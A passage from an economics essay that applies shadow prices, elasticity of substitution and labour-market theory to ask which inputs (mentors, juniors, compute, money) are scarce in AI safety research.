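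The rule also applies only to the best plan. Suppose the toy field's directors like team projects and put all 20 mentors on them. Output is 60, and 30 units of compute are idle. Under the best plan, another unit of compute would be worth 2/3, so the idle units don't show that the field has more compute than it needs.

### How far a shadow price holds

Shadow prices describe small changes. In the toy field, each additional mentor adds 7/3 to output until there are 35, as the field cuts back compute-heavy projects and runs more team projects. With 35 mentors, it runs 30 team projects and 5 compute-heavy ones, and produces 115. A 36th mentor would add nothing, because all 120 juniors are busy, leaving none for another team project, and there is no spare compute for another compute-heavy one.

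The table below shows the prices for different numbers of mentors, with juniors still at 120 and compute at 50.

| Mentors available | Price of a mentor | Price of a unit of compute | Price of a junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5 to 35 | 7/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| More than 35 | 0 | 5/4 | 7/16 |

When mentors are very scarce, each one should run a compute-heavy project, and some compute is left over. When mentors are plentiful, juniors become worth 7/16 each. An extra junior allows a quarter of a team project, which adds 3/4, but freeing the compute for it means giving up a sixteenth of a compute-heavy project, which loses 5/16.

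In any linear programme, an input's shadow price never rises as its own supply grows, because other limits start to bind. Making mentors more plentiful, for example, cannot raise the shadow price of a mentor. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama proved this in *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws* (2025), where they modelled a cell's use of nutrients for growth as an optimisation problem. The result extends to nonlinear problems without increasing returns. It does not extend to a field in which ten researchers together achieve more than ten times as much as one, and Koopmans warned that increasing returns call for quite different methods.

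When one input becomes more plentiful, the shadow prices of the others can rise or fall. In the table, compute and juniors become more valuable as the number of mentors grows, so successfully training more mentors would leave the field short of another input.

At exactly 35 mentors, there is no single correct price for a mentor, because losing one would reduce output by 7/3 while gaining one would add nothing. Another junior would also add nothing, even though all the juniors are busy, because all the mentors are busy too. Complementary slackness requires an idle input to have a price of zero, but it doesn't require a fully used input to have a positive price. If the field gained one mentor and 5⅓ juniors together, output would rise by 7/3. Testing one input at a time would miss this gain, as it did for the small lab that needed both a cluster and an engineer, although here the inputs can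 be added in fractional amounts.

Software for solving linear programmes usually reports how far each limit can move before its shadow price changes. The economics lecture notes *Linear Programming Notes VII* stress that these ranges assume only one thing changes at a time. Few changes in a research field meet that condition. A new fellowship brings in both juniors and mentors, and a large new funder may increase every input at once.

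### Why prices per unit mislead

A mentor's shadow price in the toy field is three and a half times that of a unit of compute, but costs can reverse the ranking, as they did at the driving school. Suppose a mentor costs $400,000 a year and a unit of compute $50,000. A million dollars then pays for either 2.5 mentors, who add 5.8 units of output, or 20 units of compute, which add 13.3, more than twice as much.

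The shadow price also depends on the choice of units. A block of ten units of compute would have a shadow price of 6.7, well above a mentor's, but the result per dollar would be the same.

Both purchases stay within the range in which the prices hold, so 5.8 and 13.3 are exact. Compute loses its advantage after $1.5 million, when the field has 80 units and all 20 mentors are running compute-heavy projects. More compute would then add nothing because nobody is free to direct its use.

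### When only the budget binds

The calculation so far has held the field's inputs fixed. Its 20 mentors and 50 units of compute cost $10.5 million a year (the juniors are treated as free). A planner who could reallocate that sum at the same prices would employ 2.5 fewer mentors and buy 20 more units of compute. Losing the mentors would reduce output by 5.8 units and the added compute would raise it by 13.3, so output would rise from 80 to 87.5 at no extra cost. The field would then have 17.5 mentors and 70 units of compute, exactly enough for 17.5 compute-heavy projects.

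One more mentor would now add 3.33 units of output, and one more unit of compute would add 0.42. Dividing each figure by the input's cost gives 8.3 units of output per million dollars, so moving more money between mentors and compute would not help. Another million dollars, divided between them in the right proportions, would pay for one and two-thirds more compute-heavy projects, which would produce the same 8.3 units.

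Lagrange's method shows that this is a general rule. If a planner can buy researchers, L, at price p_L and compute, K, at price p_K, the only limit is the budget: p_L × L + p_K × K = B. With a charge of λ on each dollar spent, the planner should buy each input until

marginal product of L / p_L = marginal product of K / p_K = λ

Here λ is the extra output from one more dollar. In the Cobb-Douglas field with 100 researchers and 25 units of compute, a unit of compute added as much output as four researchers, so that mix would be right only if a unit of compute cost four times as much as a researcher. With σ at 0.5, compute would have to cost 16 times as much.

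Under these conditions, an input's shadow price is its market price multiplied by λ. The shadow prices therefore add no information beyond the market prices and the value of an extra dollar. The field is short of money, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is short of mentors or of compute. Sceptics of "talent constraints" had this situation in mind when they argued that capable funders would keep the returns on different inputs about equal.

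Kantorovich's method turned out to be more useful outside the Soviet Union than he expected in 1939, when he believed that most of his planning problems arose only in the Soviet economy. He wrote that a capitalist buys whichever raw material is cheapest and makes whatever sells for the most, while a Soviet enterprise has to fulfil its plan with the materials it can get. This contrast was partly right. Koopmans noted in his lecture that a centrally directed economy may allot fuel, materials and labour separately, while in a market economy with some rationing of capital, a single allotment of money could replace most of these limits. A research field is somewhere between the two, because it can buy compute much as a capitalist buys raw materials but has to manage with roughly the mentors it has.

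### The gap between shadow price and market price

An input is a binding constraint separate from the budget when money can't quickly buy more of it. One can measure how tightly it binds by putting a dollar value on output, then comparing the input's shadow price with its market price.

Suppose a funder values each unit of the toy field's output at $200,000. It can rent as much compute as it wants for $50,000 a unit. Mentors still cost $400,000 each, but the funder cannot find a 21st. It will rent compute until the field has 80 units. Compute then no longer binds, because the funder has all it wants at that price.

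One more mentor, with four more units of compute, would run a project worth $1 million. The compute would cost $200,000, so the mentor's shadow price is $800,000. That is $400,000 more than the market price, so the funder would gain by paying up to $400,000, on top of the mentor's normal cost, to anyone who could supply another mentor.

A less generous funder might value a unit of output at only $120,000, making the same project worth $600,000. Subtracting $200,000 for compute leaves $400,000, which is exactly what the mentor costs, so the gap disappears even though the field has no more mentors than before. The gap therefore depends on how much money is available as well as on how scarce mentors are. If funding grows much faster than the supply of mentors, as it may have done in AI safety since 2024, funders will accept less output per dollar and the gap will widen, even if nobody leaves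 the field.

The size of the gap also depends on how long the field has to respond. Almost nobody can become a mentor within a month, but some of the toy field's juniors could within five years, so over that period the gap could not stay far above the cost of training them. A plan covering all five years might therefore give those juniors a positive shadow price, even though another junior is worth nothing this year. A funder would also have to compare spending now with saving for later, which the one-year model leaves out.

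Finally, an input's shadow price can differ between a single organisation and the whole field. If one organisation hires a mentor away from another, it may gain $800,000 worth of output while the field gains nothing. An organisation's willingness to pay for mentors can therefore be a poor guide to what a new mentor would add to the field.

Sometimes there is no market price to compare with a shadow price. A discussion in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* mentioned road design, where a planner may need a shadow price for the lives or time a better road would save. Grantmakers' attention has no market price either, so the value of what they do can only be compared with the cost of employing them.

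### What ecologists make of the same problem

Ecologists have also argued about limiting inputs. Under Liebig's law of the minimum, a plant's growth depends only on whichever resource is scarcest relative to its needs, as in the Leontief production function. Bloom, Chapin and Mooney (1985), in *Resource limitation in plants*, compared plants to business firms. A plant that is short only of nitrogen is putting too much tissue into getting water and light, so it should grow more roots and fewer leaves until all its resources limit it equally. This is the planner's rule of equal value per dollar, applied to tissue instead of money.

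*Plant allocation and the multiple limitation hypothesis* (Gleeson and Tilman, 1992) argues that even a well-adjusted plant is unlikely to respond strongly to every resource an experimenter adds, partly because some resources are harder for the plant to obtain than others. In the toy field, for example, once the planner has spent the budget as well as possible, a free mentor is worth eight times as much as a free unit of compute because a mentor costs eight times as much. An experimenter who added one unit of each would see a clear effect from the mentor but might miss the effect of the compute, even though a dollar's worth of either is equally valuable.

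Experiments have not decided between the two theories. In *Resource limitation in a competitive context determines complex plant responses* (2013), Farrior, Tilman and colleagues added nitrogen and water in different combinations to 36 plots of Minnesota grassland. The plants responded to both, which contradicts the simple form of Liebig's law. But plants given more water grew more fine roots, at least where nitrogen was low, whereas a plant balancing its resources should have needed fewer.

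Farrior and colleagues explained the results with a model in which the limiting resource changes during the season. Water limits growth in dry spells, and light and nitrogen limit it after rain. Watering shortens the dry spells, so nitrogen limits growth for more of the year and the plant benefits more from roots that collect nitrogen. Plants in the model also compete. They grow more roots than would be best for a plant growing alone, because the extra roots take water and nitrogen from neighbouring plants.

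Research organisations that bid for each other's mentors may overinvest in recruitment for much the same reason. A team's scarce input may also change during the year. The team might wait for processors in the weeks before a conference deadline and for its mentor's comments in the weeks after. If asked once a year what holds it back, the team could reasonably name both, even if only one was ever scarce at a time.

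## Measuring how well one research input replaces another

The examples so far took the elasticity of substitution, σ, as given, but anyone applying these models to a real field needs at least a rough measurement of it. A well-run research group tends to acquire more of everything, so checking whether successful groups have a lot of both inputs reveals very little about σ.

### Why correlations mislead

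Suppose extra mentoring and extra compute each add 2 units to a lab's yearly output, whether or not the lab has the other. Without either, an ordinary lab produces 10 units a year and a well-run lab produces 13. Funders give both inputs to well-run labs and one or neither to ordinary labs.

Measured output is 10 in labs with neither mentoring nor compute, 12 in labs with one of them and 17 in labs with both. Mentoring therefore seems to add 2 without compute and 5 with it. The apparent complementarity comes entirely from good management, which the figures leave out.

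Some of the evidence on compute has this weakness. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) cites work by Hao and colleagues, who found that access to GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, correlated with better publication outcomes and more citations. The GPUs may have improved the papers, but strong groups also find it easier to get GPUs.

Economists have studied this problem mostly in companies. The handbook chapter *Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012) reviews their work, which relies on two main tests.

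The adoption test checks whether organisations that have one input or practice are especially likely to have the other, as they should be if the two are complements and managers choose sensibly. The test needs no data on output, but anything else that makes both inputs attractive, such as a rich funder or a capable director, produces the same pattern. Conversely, even strong complements will rarely appear together if one funder pays for compute, another pays for mentors and each avoids labs that the other supports.

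The performance test compares the output of organisations that have neither input, one of them or both. It would indicate complementarity in the well-run labs above even though there is none, and it can also miss complementarity that exists. The small lab described earlier would lose 3 units by buying a computing cluster without hiring an engineer, so a sensible director wouldn't do it. The labs that do buy only a cluster will mostly be unusual ones, perhaps with a student who already knows how to run it. If they do well, an engineer will look less useful than one would be in an ordinary lab.

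So the adoption test works best when managers choose well, and the performance test works best when they choose almost at random. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012) used both on 189 firms. They found that firms were most likely to adopt personnel-management software if they also had performance pay and analysed their personnel data, and they tested whether the combination brought a productivity premium. Passing both tests is better evidence than passing one, though a well-run firm might pass both for other reasons. This difficulty arises because organisations choose their own practices. The blog post *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (2007) describes a paper by Susan Athey and Scott Stern that addresses it.

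### When people or buildings disappear

A research group sometimes loses an input for reasons unrelated to how well it is run. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) used both events to compare the value of people and facilities. Neither the dismissals nor the bombs targeted departments already in decline, so departments that lost little show roughly what would have happened to the others without their losses.

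When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm.

A given percentage change in scientists therefore mattered four times as much as the same percentage change in facilities. But σ can't be determined from this ratio alone. A Cobb-Douglas department, where σ is 1, would have the same ratio if the weights were 0.8 on scientists and 0.2 on facilities, and so would a department with a σ of 0.5 and suitable amounts of each. To estimate σ, one would have to check whether departments that lost both people and buildings did worse than expected from the effects of each loss separately.

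The difference in recovery has more to do with supply, because a university can rebuild a laboratory faster than it can replace a generation of scientists. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, draw the same conclusion from the wider literature. In their data, losses of people also appear to explain most of the fall in Ukrainian research output since the war began. The historical ratio may not apply to AI research, where experiments depend much more on expensive equipment.

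Waldinger's earlier papers are more relevant to mentors and juniors. The data company Clarivate reports that he found no harm to the publications of established scholars whose colleagues had been dismissed, but that younger scientists who lost their professors did suffer. This suggests that a senior researcher raises the output of juniors more than that of established colleagues. Mentors and juniors would then be complements in the weak sense, but this doesn't show how many juniors one mentor can usefully supervise.

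*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) provides a similar test by studying the collaborators of 112 star scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. In an early version of the study, described by MIT News, collaborations already under way were unaffected and the decline began only several years after the death.

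The delay fits better with a loss of ideas for later projects than with the loss of a skill that projects could not do without, as in Kremer's O-ring model. Losing such a skill should have hurt the work under way most. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the decline depended more on how close a collaborator's ideas were to the star's than on physical or social closeness. The average decline seems modest for the loss of a star, so collaborators may have replaced much of what they lost, though this depends on how much of their work had involved the star.

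Replacement looks easier still at the level of a whole field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the research areas of 452 star life scientists who died early. Collaborators published far fewer papers in those areas afterwards, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Many of the additional papers came from scientists new to the area, and they were unusually likely to be highly cited. Not all of this increase is ordinary substitution. If outsiders had stayed away while the star dominated the area, the death removed an obstacle as well as an input.

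### Researchers and compute at AI companies

Another way to estimate σ uses prices, and it doesn't require any measure of output. It assumes that companies follow the planner's rule of equal value per dollar. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, such a company uses more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift depends on σ:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

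If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using about 5% more compute per researcher, σ is about 0.5.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used this equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Before their paper, people arguing about AI research had to use estimates from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes one such estimate, a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing.

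Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed a CES function with constant returns and allowed for permanent differences between the companies. Their basic version gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute easy to substitute.

In their other version, researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, rather than compute itself. These experiments take more compute every year because the best models keep growing, so Whitfill and Wu measured the input as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's main models. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs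 must be used in fixed proportions.

The estimates differ because one uses the price of a given amount of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. In both versions, wages took a shrinking share of spending. If companies spend a growing share on an input as it gets cheaper, they are substituting towards it, but if its price is rising, they presumably can't easily do without it.

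The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using a fixed ratio especially weakens the near-frontier version, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why that version fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and the companies were increasing all their inputs at once, so the earlier problem with correlations applies here too.

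With other samples and other ways of measuring prices and wages, the near-frontier version's estimates of σ stayed between −0.77 and 0.13, while the basic version's ranged from 0.89 to 2.77. The 0.89 came from a different calculation of compute prices. So even if one accepts the basic version, it is not certain that σ is above one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It lists the substitutability of researchers and compute among the things AI companies could help measure.

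### Narrower estimates from 2026

Some newer experiments measure how far better judgement can replace compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had participants work on eight AI research problems by proposing experiments and interpreting the results. The same AI coder carried out everyone's experiments, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100 processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the benchmark. The best AI model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts reached the final score of o1, an older model, with only about 7% of the compute o1 used.

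Good design can replace some compute, at least on small problems that a computer can score quickly. This is evidence against fixed proportions, but it doesn't give a value for σ, because Jaffe and Sherburn define skill by the compute it saves and don't separately measure how much skill went in. They came closest when they made one model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with compute, while the total cost of a run rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

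Extra compute may not make up for poor experiment design. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which the AI agent Codex repeated its research on eight topics with faster processors. The average review score of its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the authors concluded that experiment design was the limiting factor. But they changed only the processors. They would have had to vary the design as well to find out whether extra compute would have helped a better designer.

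AI agents can also replace human labour, though perhaps only up to a point. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents kept up with people until the budget reached a certain level, between $0 and $3,000 depending on the model, and then fell behind. They seem to replace people well for the easier improvements and poorly for the rest, so an average σ would describe neither. The earlier example in which AI systems replaced juniors perfectly may therefore apply to only part of a junior's work.

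Kwa (2026), in a note for METR that some of his colleagues disagree with, estimated σ between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. He used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double their code output, however much AI sped up coding, because the other work would fill their day. If σ were 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to speed up coding 114 times, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers this implausible and puts σ at 0.5 or more.

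The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI systems may write longer code for the same job. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many lines, which would make the real increase 4.4-fold. A σ of 0.3 would then require coding to be only about 20 times faster by his formula, which is harder to rule out.

### Adding one input, the other, both or neither

A factorial experiment avoids most of these problems by assigning the inputs at random. One group gets input A, another gets input B, a third gets both and a fourth gets neither. The interaction is

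(both + neither) − (A only + B only)

If this is positive, the inputs are complements. The performance test uses the same comparison, but here random assignment makes the four groups alike on average, so good management cannot produce the result.

Ecologists have run hundreds of these experiments, because they can fertilise plots of land or tanks of water more or less as they like. Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, gathered 641 studies that added nitrogen, phosphorus, both or neither to plants and algae. They counted a response if growth was at least 38.5% higher than in the untreated group. The table shows how they classified the results.

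| Type of limitation | What raised growth | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Only both nutrients together | 18% |
| Independent | Either nutrient alone | 10% |
| Serial | One nutrient alone, and the other only once the first was present | 22% |
| Single | Only one of the nutrients | 15% |
| No response | Neither nutrient, alone or together | 20% |
| Negative | Some treatment reduced growth, or the two together added less than expected | 15% |

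Testing the nutrients one at a time would have shown no response in the 18% of studies with simultaneous limitation. In 59 studies, adding one nutrient reduced growth, but adding both reversed the reduction. Many of the negative results resemble the case of the lab that bought a cluster without an engineer.

The shares depend heavily on how much growth counts as a response. Simultaneous and independent limitation together make up 28% of studies at the chosen cut-off, but about 40% at a cut-off of 5% growth. Studies that found independent limitation tended to last longer, perhaps because the mix of species had time to change. A research experiment that ended after six months could similarly miss the benefits of hiring or of choosing a different project.

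In 54% of the studies, the nutrients showed some kind of synergy, meaning that adding both increased growth by more than the sum of their separate effects. This makes them complements in the weak sense, but it does not imply that σ is below one. In the Cobb-Douglas field, where σ is exactly one, doubling either researchers or compute alone raises output by about 41%, while doubling both raises it by 100%, which is more than the 82% sum of the separate gains.

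An experimenter can test whether σ is below one by doubling each input separately, then doubling both together. The two separate effects should be multiplied, not added, and their product compared with the joint effect. For example, with a σ of 0.5, doubling researchers multiplies output by 1.11 and doubling compute multiplies it by 1.67. The product is 1.85, which is less than the factor of 2 from doubling both. If σ were above one, the product would be more than 2.

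Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice as much of both, but few managers could answer precisely enough by intuition. Suppose a manager thinks that doubling both would double progress, and that doubling either one alone would help equally. If doubling one alone would add 50% to progress, the inputs are perfect substitutes. If it would add 41%, σ is 1, and if it would add 33%, σ is 0.5.

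### What an experiment in AI safety would need

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of σ for any pair of inputs in AI safety. The company estimates cover firms that build AI models, and count a new engineer and a head of research as the same kind of labour. The historical studies suggest that losing professors harms younger scientists, but they don't show how much the benefit of an extra junior falls as a mentor takes on more juniors. There seems to be no comparable evidence on grantmakers' time.

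A funder could give a basic grant to teams it considers good enough to support, then use a lottery to decide which also get more money for salaries, more hours with a mentor or a larger compute budget. Three inputs make eight combinations, including no extras and all three, so 160 teams would allow 20 in each group. Two or three years later, reviewers who didn't know what each team had received could judge its work. This design needs fewer teams than three separate experiments because every team helps to estimate the effect of every input.

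Money and mentoring would both complicate the design. A team with extra money could spend it on compute or hire its own mentor, so the funder would have to restrict what the money could buy. The funder could also let some teams spend freely, to see which input they chose. Mentors would have to take the time for extra mentoring from their other work. If they took it from the teams that lost the lottery, the experiment would overstate what mentoring adds.

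Compute would be easier to vary. Instead of offering every fellow $8,000 of compute a month, MATS could give a randomly chosen half $4,000 and the other half $12,000 at no extra cost. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose a similar lottery of compute budgets for AI research in general, but they note that few organisations could afford to test ideas at the scale of the largest models.

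The biggest obstacle is recruiting enough participants. Suppose a cohort of 120 fellows were split evenly between extra compute, extra mentoring, both and neither. Under the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the effect of compute alone would have to be at least half a standard deviation to be detected. An interaction would have to be about twice as large, because estimating it means comparing four groups of 30 rather than two groups of 60. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 3,100 fellows, more than all the field's research fellowships are likely to produce in 2026.

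## What wages reveal about scarcity

Nobody is likely to run an experiment with 3,100 fellows, but employers publish salaries all the time, and under some conditions a salary measures what one more worker is worth. At the driving school, an extra hour of instruction was worth $50 and instructors asked for $30. If a town has several such schools, each gains by hiring at $30, so they compete for instructors and the wage rises. The schools also give more lessons and have to cut prices to fill them, so an extra hour brings in less. They stop hiring when another hour costs as much as it earns:

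w = p × marginal product of labour

Here w is the wage and p is the value of a unit of output to the employer. This is the planner's rule of equal value per dollar, with λ = 1/p.

If AI safety worked like this, anyone could find out how much one more mentor or junior was worth by reading job adverts. But some employers can influence the wage, others can't or won't pay the market rate, and the highest bidders mostly want something other than safety.

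### When hiring one person raises everyone's pay

A small employer in a big city can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage. An employer that dominates its labor market has what economists call monopsony power. It has to raise pay to attract more people, and its existing staff will usually expect the same raise.

Suppose a lab employs 20 researchers at $200,000 each and would have to offer $205,000 to attract a 21st. Raising the other 20 to the same salary would cost another $100,000, so the 21st researcher would cost $305,000 in total. The lab will stay at 20 if another researcher is worth $290,000 to it, even though it pays its current researchers only $200,000 each.

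In general, one more worker costs the wage plus the raise for everyone already there, w + L × dw/dL. If ε is the elasticity of labour supply to this one employer, the second term equals w/ε. The employer therefore hires until

value of the marginal product = w(1 + 1/ε)

In the example, 2.5% more pay attracts 5% more staff, so ε is 2 and the value of the marginal product is 1.5 times the wage. If ε were 10, that value would be only 10% above the wage, and the competitive rule would be nearly right.

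Sokolova and Sorensen published a meta-analysis of ε estimates in 2021. According to *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), their results imply that firms could hold wages about 12% below the marginal product, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 7. The estimates depend heavily on method. Studies that measure how wages vary with employment and invert the result give a median ε of about 14. Studies that estimate ε directly give much lower figures, but show strong signs of selective reporting.

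A gap of 12% would hardly matter for ranking inputs, but specialists may have fewer employers to choose from than most workers. Lehr (2025) studied the power of US companies over the inventors they employ. In his model, this power reduces research employment and economic growth, and does more damage if the largest companies hold back hiring the most. In AI safety, a machine learning engineer can threaten to leave for an AI company, so no single non-profit has much power over the engineer's pay. A specialist in AI treaties probably has fewer alternatives, so the gap between pay and value could be wider.

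### How a larger budget divides between pay and people

A funder that supports much of a field faces a similar problem on a larger scale. When it spends more, its grantees compete for the same people, so some of the new money goes on higher pay. The amount depends on η, the elasticity of labour supply to the whole field. This is normally lower than ε, because one employer can recruit from another but the field has to attract people from outside it.

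If the number of people willing to work in the field is L = A × w^η, where A is a constant, then the total wage bill is

B = w × L = A × w^(1+η)

Pay therefore grows in proportion to B^(1/(1+η)) and headcount in proportion to B^(η/(1+η)). Measured in logarithms, a share η/(1+η) of the budget's growth goes to headcount and the rest goes to pay.

Coefficient's spending on AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The table shows what a sixfold rise in a field's total wage bill would buy.

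| Supply elasticity (η) | Headcount multiplied by | Pay multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

AI safety does not match this example exactly, because Coefficient also pays for compute and many researchers work for companies. The row that applies also changes over time. Few people can become mentors within a year, so η may be near 0.5 at first. If it reached 2 after several years, headcount would rise from 1.8 to 3.3 times its original level, and pay would fall from 3.3 to 1.8 times its original level.

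When η is 0.5, a funder that pays for the whole field and expands it by raising salaries spends three times the wage on each additional researcher (1 + 1/0.5 = 3). Training a newcomer who would work at the current wage would save the funder money if the training cost less than twice the annual wage for each year the newcomer stayed. Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, similarly criticised US innovation policy because the government had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train enough of them.

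*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998) provides the best-known evidence that research funding raises pay. Salaries make up most research spending, and Goolsbee argued that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Using US survey data on wages, he found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, particularly in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same raises. A general boom in demand for engineers is therefore a less likely cause.

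Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work could be 30 to 50% too high, because they count more expensive research as more research. Employers who receive no public money also face higher wages, so the subsidies crowd out some private research. In AI safety, a non-profit without a large grant could similarly lose staff when a better-funded one raises its salaries.

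Later studies of rich countries found a smaller effect or none. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (2008) compared the effects of subsidies on companies' research spending and research employment. Spending rose roughly 20% more than employment. This would mean an η of about 5 if companies spent all their research money on salaries. Some of it goes on equipment, so the true figure is probably lower. Either way, most of the money bought additional research.

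Thomson and Jensen (2013), in *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment*, found even less sign of wage inflation across 25 countries. When tax breaks made research cheaper, employment responded slightly more than earlier studies had found for spending. If higher wages had absorbed much of the money, employment should have responded less than spending. But they compared their own employment estimates with other researchers' spending estimates, so differences in data or method could hide a modest effect on wages.

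None of these studies covers a field that grew as fast as AI safety. A subsidy that expands national research by a few per cent can draw on people who were nearly ready to do the work anyway. A field that grows sixfold can't find enough mentors that way, though software engineers might fill many of the junior jobs fairly quickly.

### Attractive work and capped salaries

Some people accept lower pay for work they find interesting or important. This is hard to see in ordinary wage data because the best researchers often get both the most interesting work and the highest pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) separated two reasons why pay might differ at companies that let their researchers take part in open science. Researchers like the freedom, so they will work for less. But contact with other scientists may make them more productive, and the company may share some of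 that gain with them through higher pay.

Many scientists receive several job offers before accepting one, so Stern controlled for ability by comparing offers made to the same person. The offers with more scientific freedom tended to pay less.

This kind of discount does not necessarily hide a shortage. Suppose a non-profit can hire as many researchers as it wants for $200,000 each, although they could all earn $300,000 at a company. It will keep hiring until one more is worth only $200,000 to it, so the wage correctly measures what it would gain from another hire. The wage becomes too low a measure when only a few people care enough about the work to accept the discount, because the non-profit then has to pay more to attract anyone else, like the lab with 20 researchers.

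Pay ceilings make it even harder to infer scarcity from wages. Suppose a non-profit pays nobody more than $150,000 and can find ten suitable researchers at that salary. The tenth is worth $400,000 a year to it, and an eleventh would be worth almost as much, but nobody else suitable will accept the salary. Anyone who looked only at its payroll would think researchers were cheap and plentiful. If its board lowered the ceiling to $120,000 and two researchers left, researchers would look even cheaper on the payroll, although they had become scarcer.

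A salary ceiling also affects juniors and mentors differently. A recent graduate may give up little by working for $150,000, while an experienced researcher with a mortgage and children may give up several times that amount. A non-profit with a low ceiling can therefore have a long queue of juniors and almost no candidates to supervise them. Raising the ceiling might solve much of this problem, so the queue alone does not prove that the field lacks potential mentors.

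Non-profits keep pay low because they worry about how donors and the press will react and want to avoid resentment among existing staff. Some also think low pay selects for commitment. *Considerations on Compensation*, a post by a software engineer who donates to such organisations, argues that well-funded ones should pay market rates anyway. Some people who already support the cause may stay in industry because they can't afford a house near the office, or because they expect time at a non-profit to reduce their later earnings. High salaries would also draw the attention of engineers who have never heard of the cause. The post acknowledges that some applicants might only pretend to share the organisation's aims, but argues that a headline about salaries of $500,000 probably wouldn't do much more harm than one about $300,000.

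Juniors' pay is a poor measure of the value of their current research for another reason. MATS advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month, equivalent to $60,000 a year, which is about an eighth of what some non-profits now offer experienced researchers. But fellows also receive housing, compute and a mentor's time, and they accept a low income partly because they expect the training to raise their later pay.

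### Why AI companies pay so much

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of AI researchers' pay, from about $50,000 a year for postdoctoral researchers to more than $30 million for the most sought-after people at leading companies. Most of their colleagues earn around a million dollars. Universities and government institutes can't come close to these offers because they usually have to fit researchers into fixed pay scales.

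A person who earns thirty times as much as another isn't necessarily thirty times as good. Epoch AI argues that small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and several slightly worse people can't replace one better one. Singers meet both conditions, since millions of people can listen to the same recording. Plumbers don't meet the first, because a plumber can fix only one sink at a time.

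AI research also seems to meet both conditions. A company can build one researcher's improvement into a model that hundreds of millions of people use. If the improvement raises revenue by 0.5%, it is worth $50 million a year to a company with annual revenue of $10 billion but only $50,000 to one with $10 million, even though the researcher is equally skilled in both cases.

Limited compute makes it hard to make up for less skilled researchers by hiring more of them. In an example from Epoch AI, a company can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two experiments. Firms in Kremer's O-ring model also have difficulty replacing quality with quantity.

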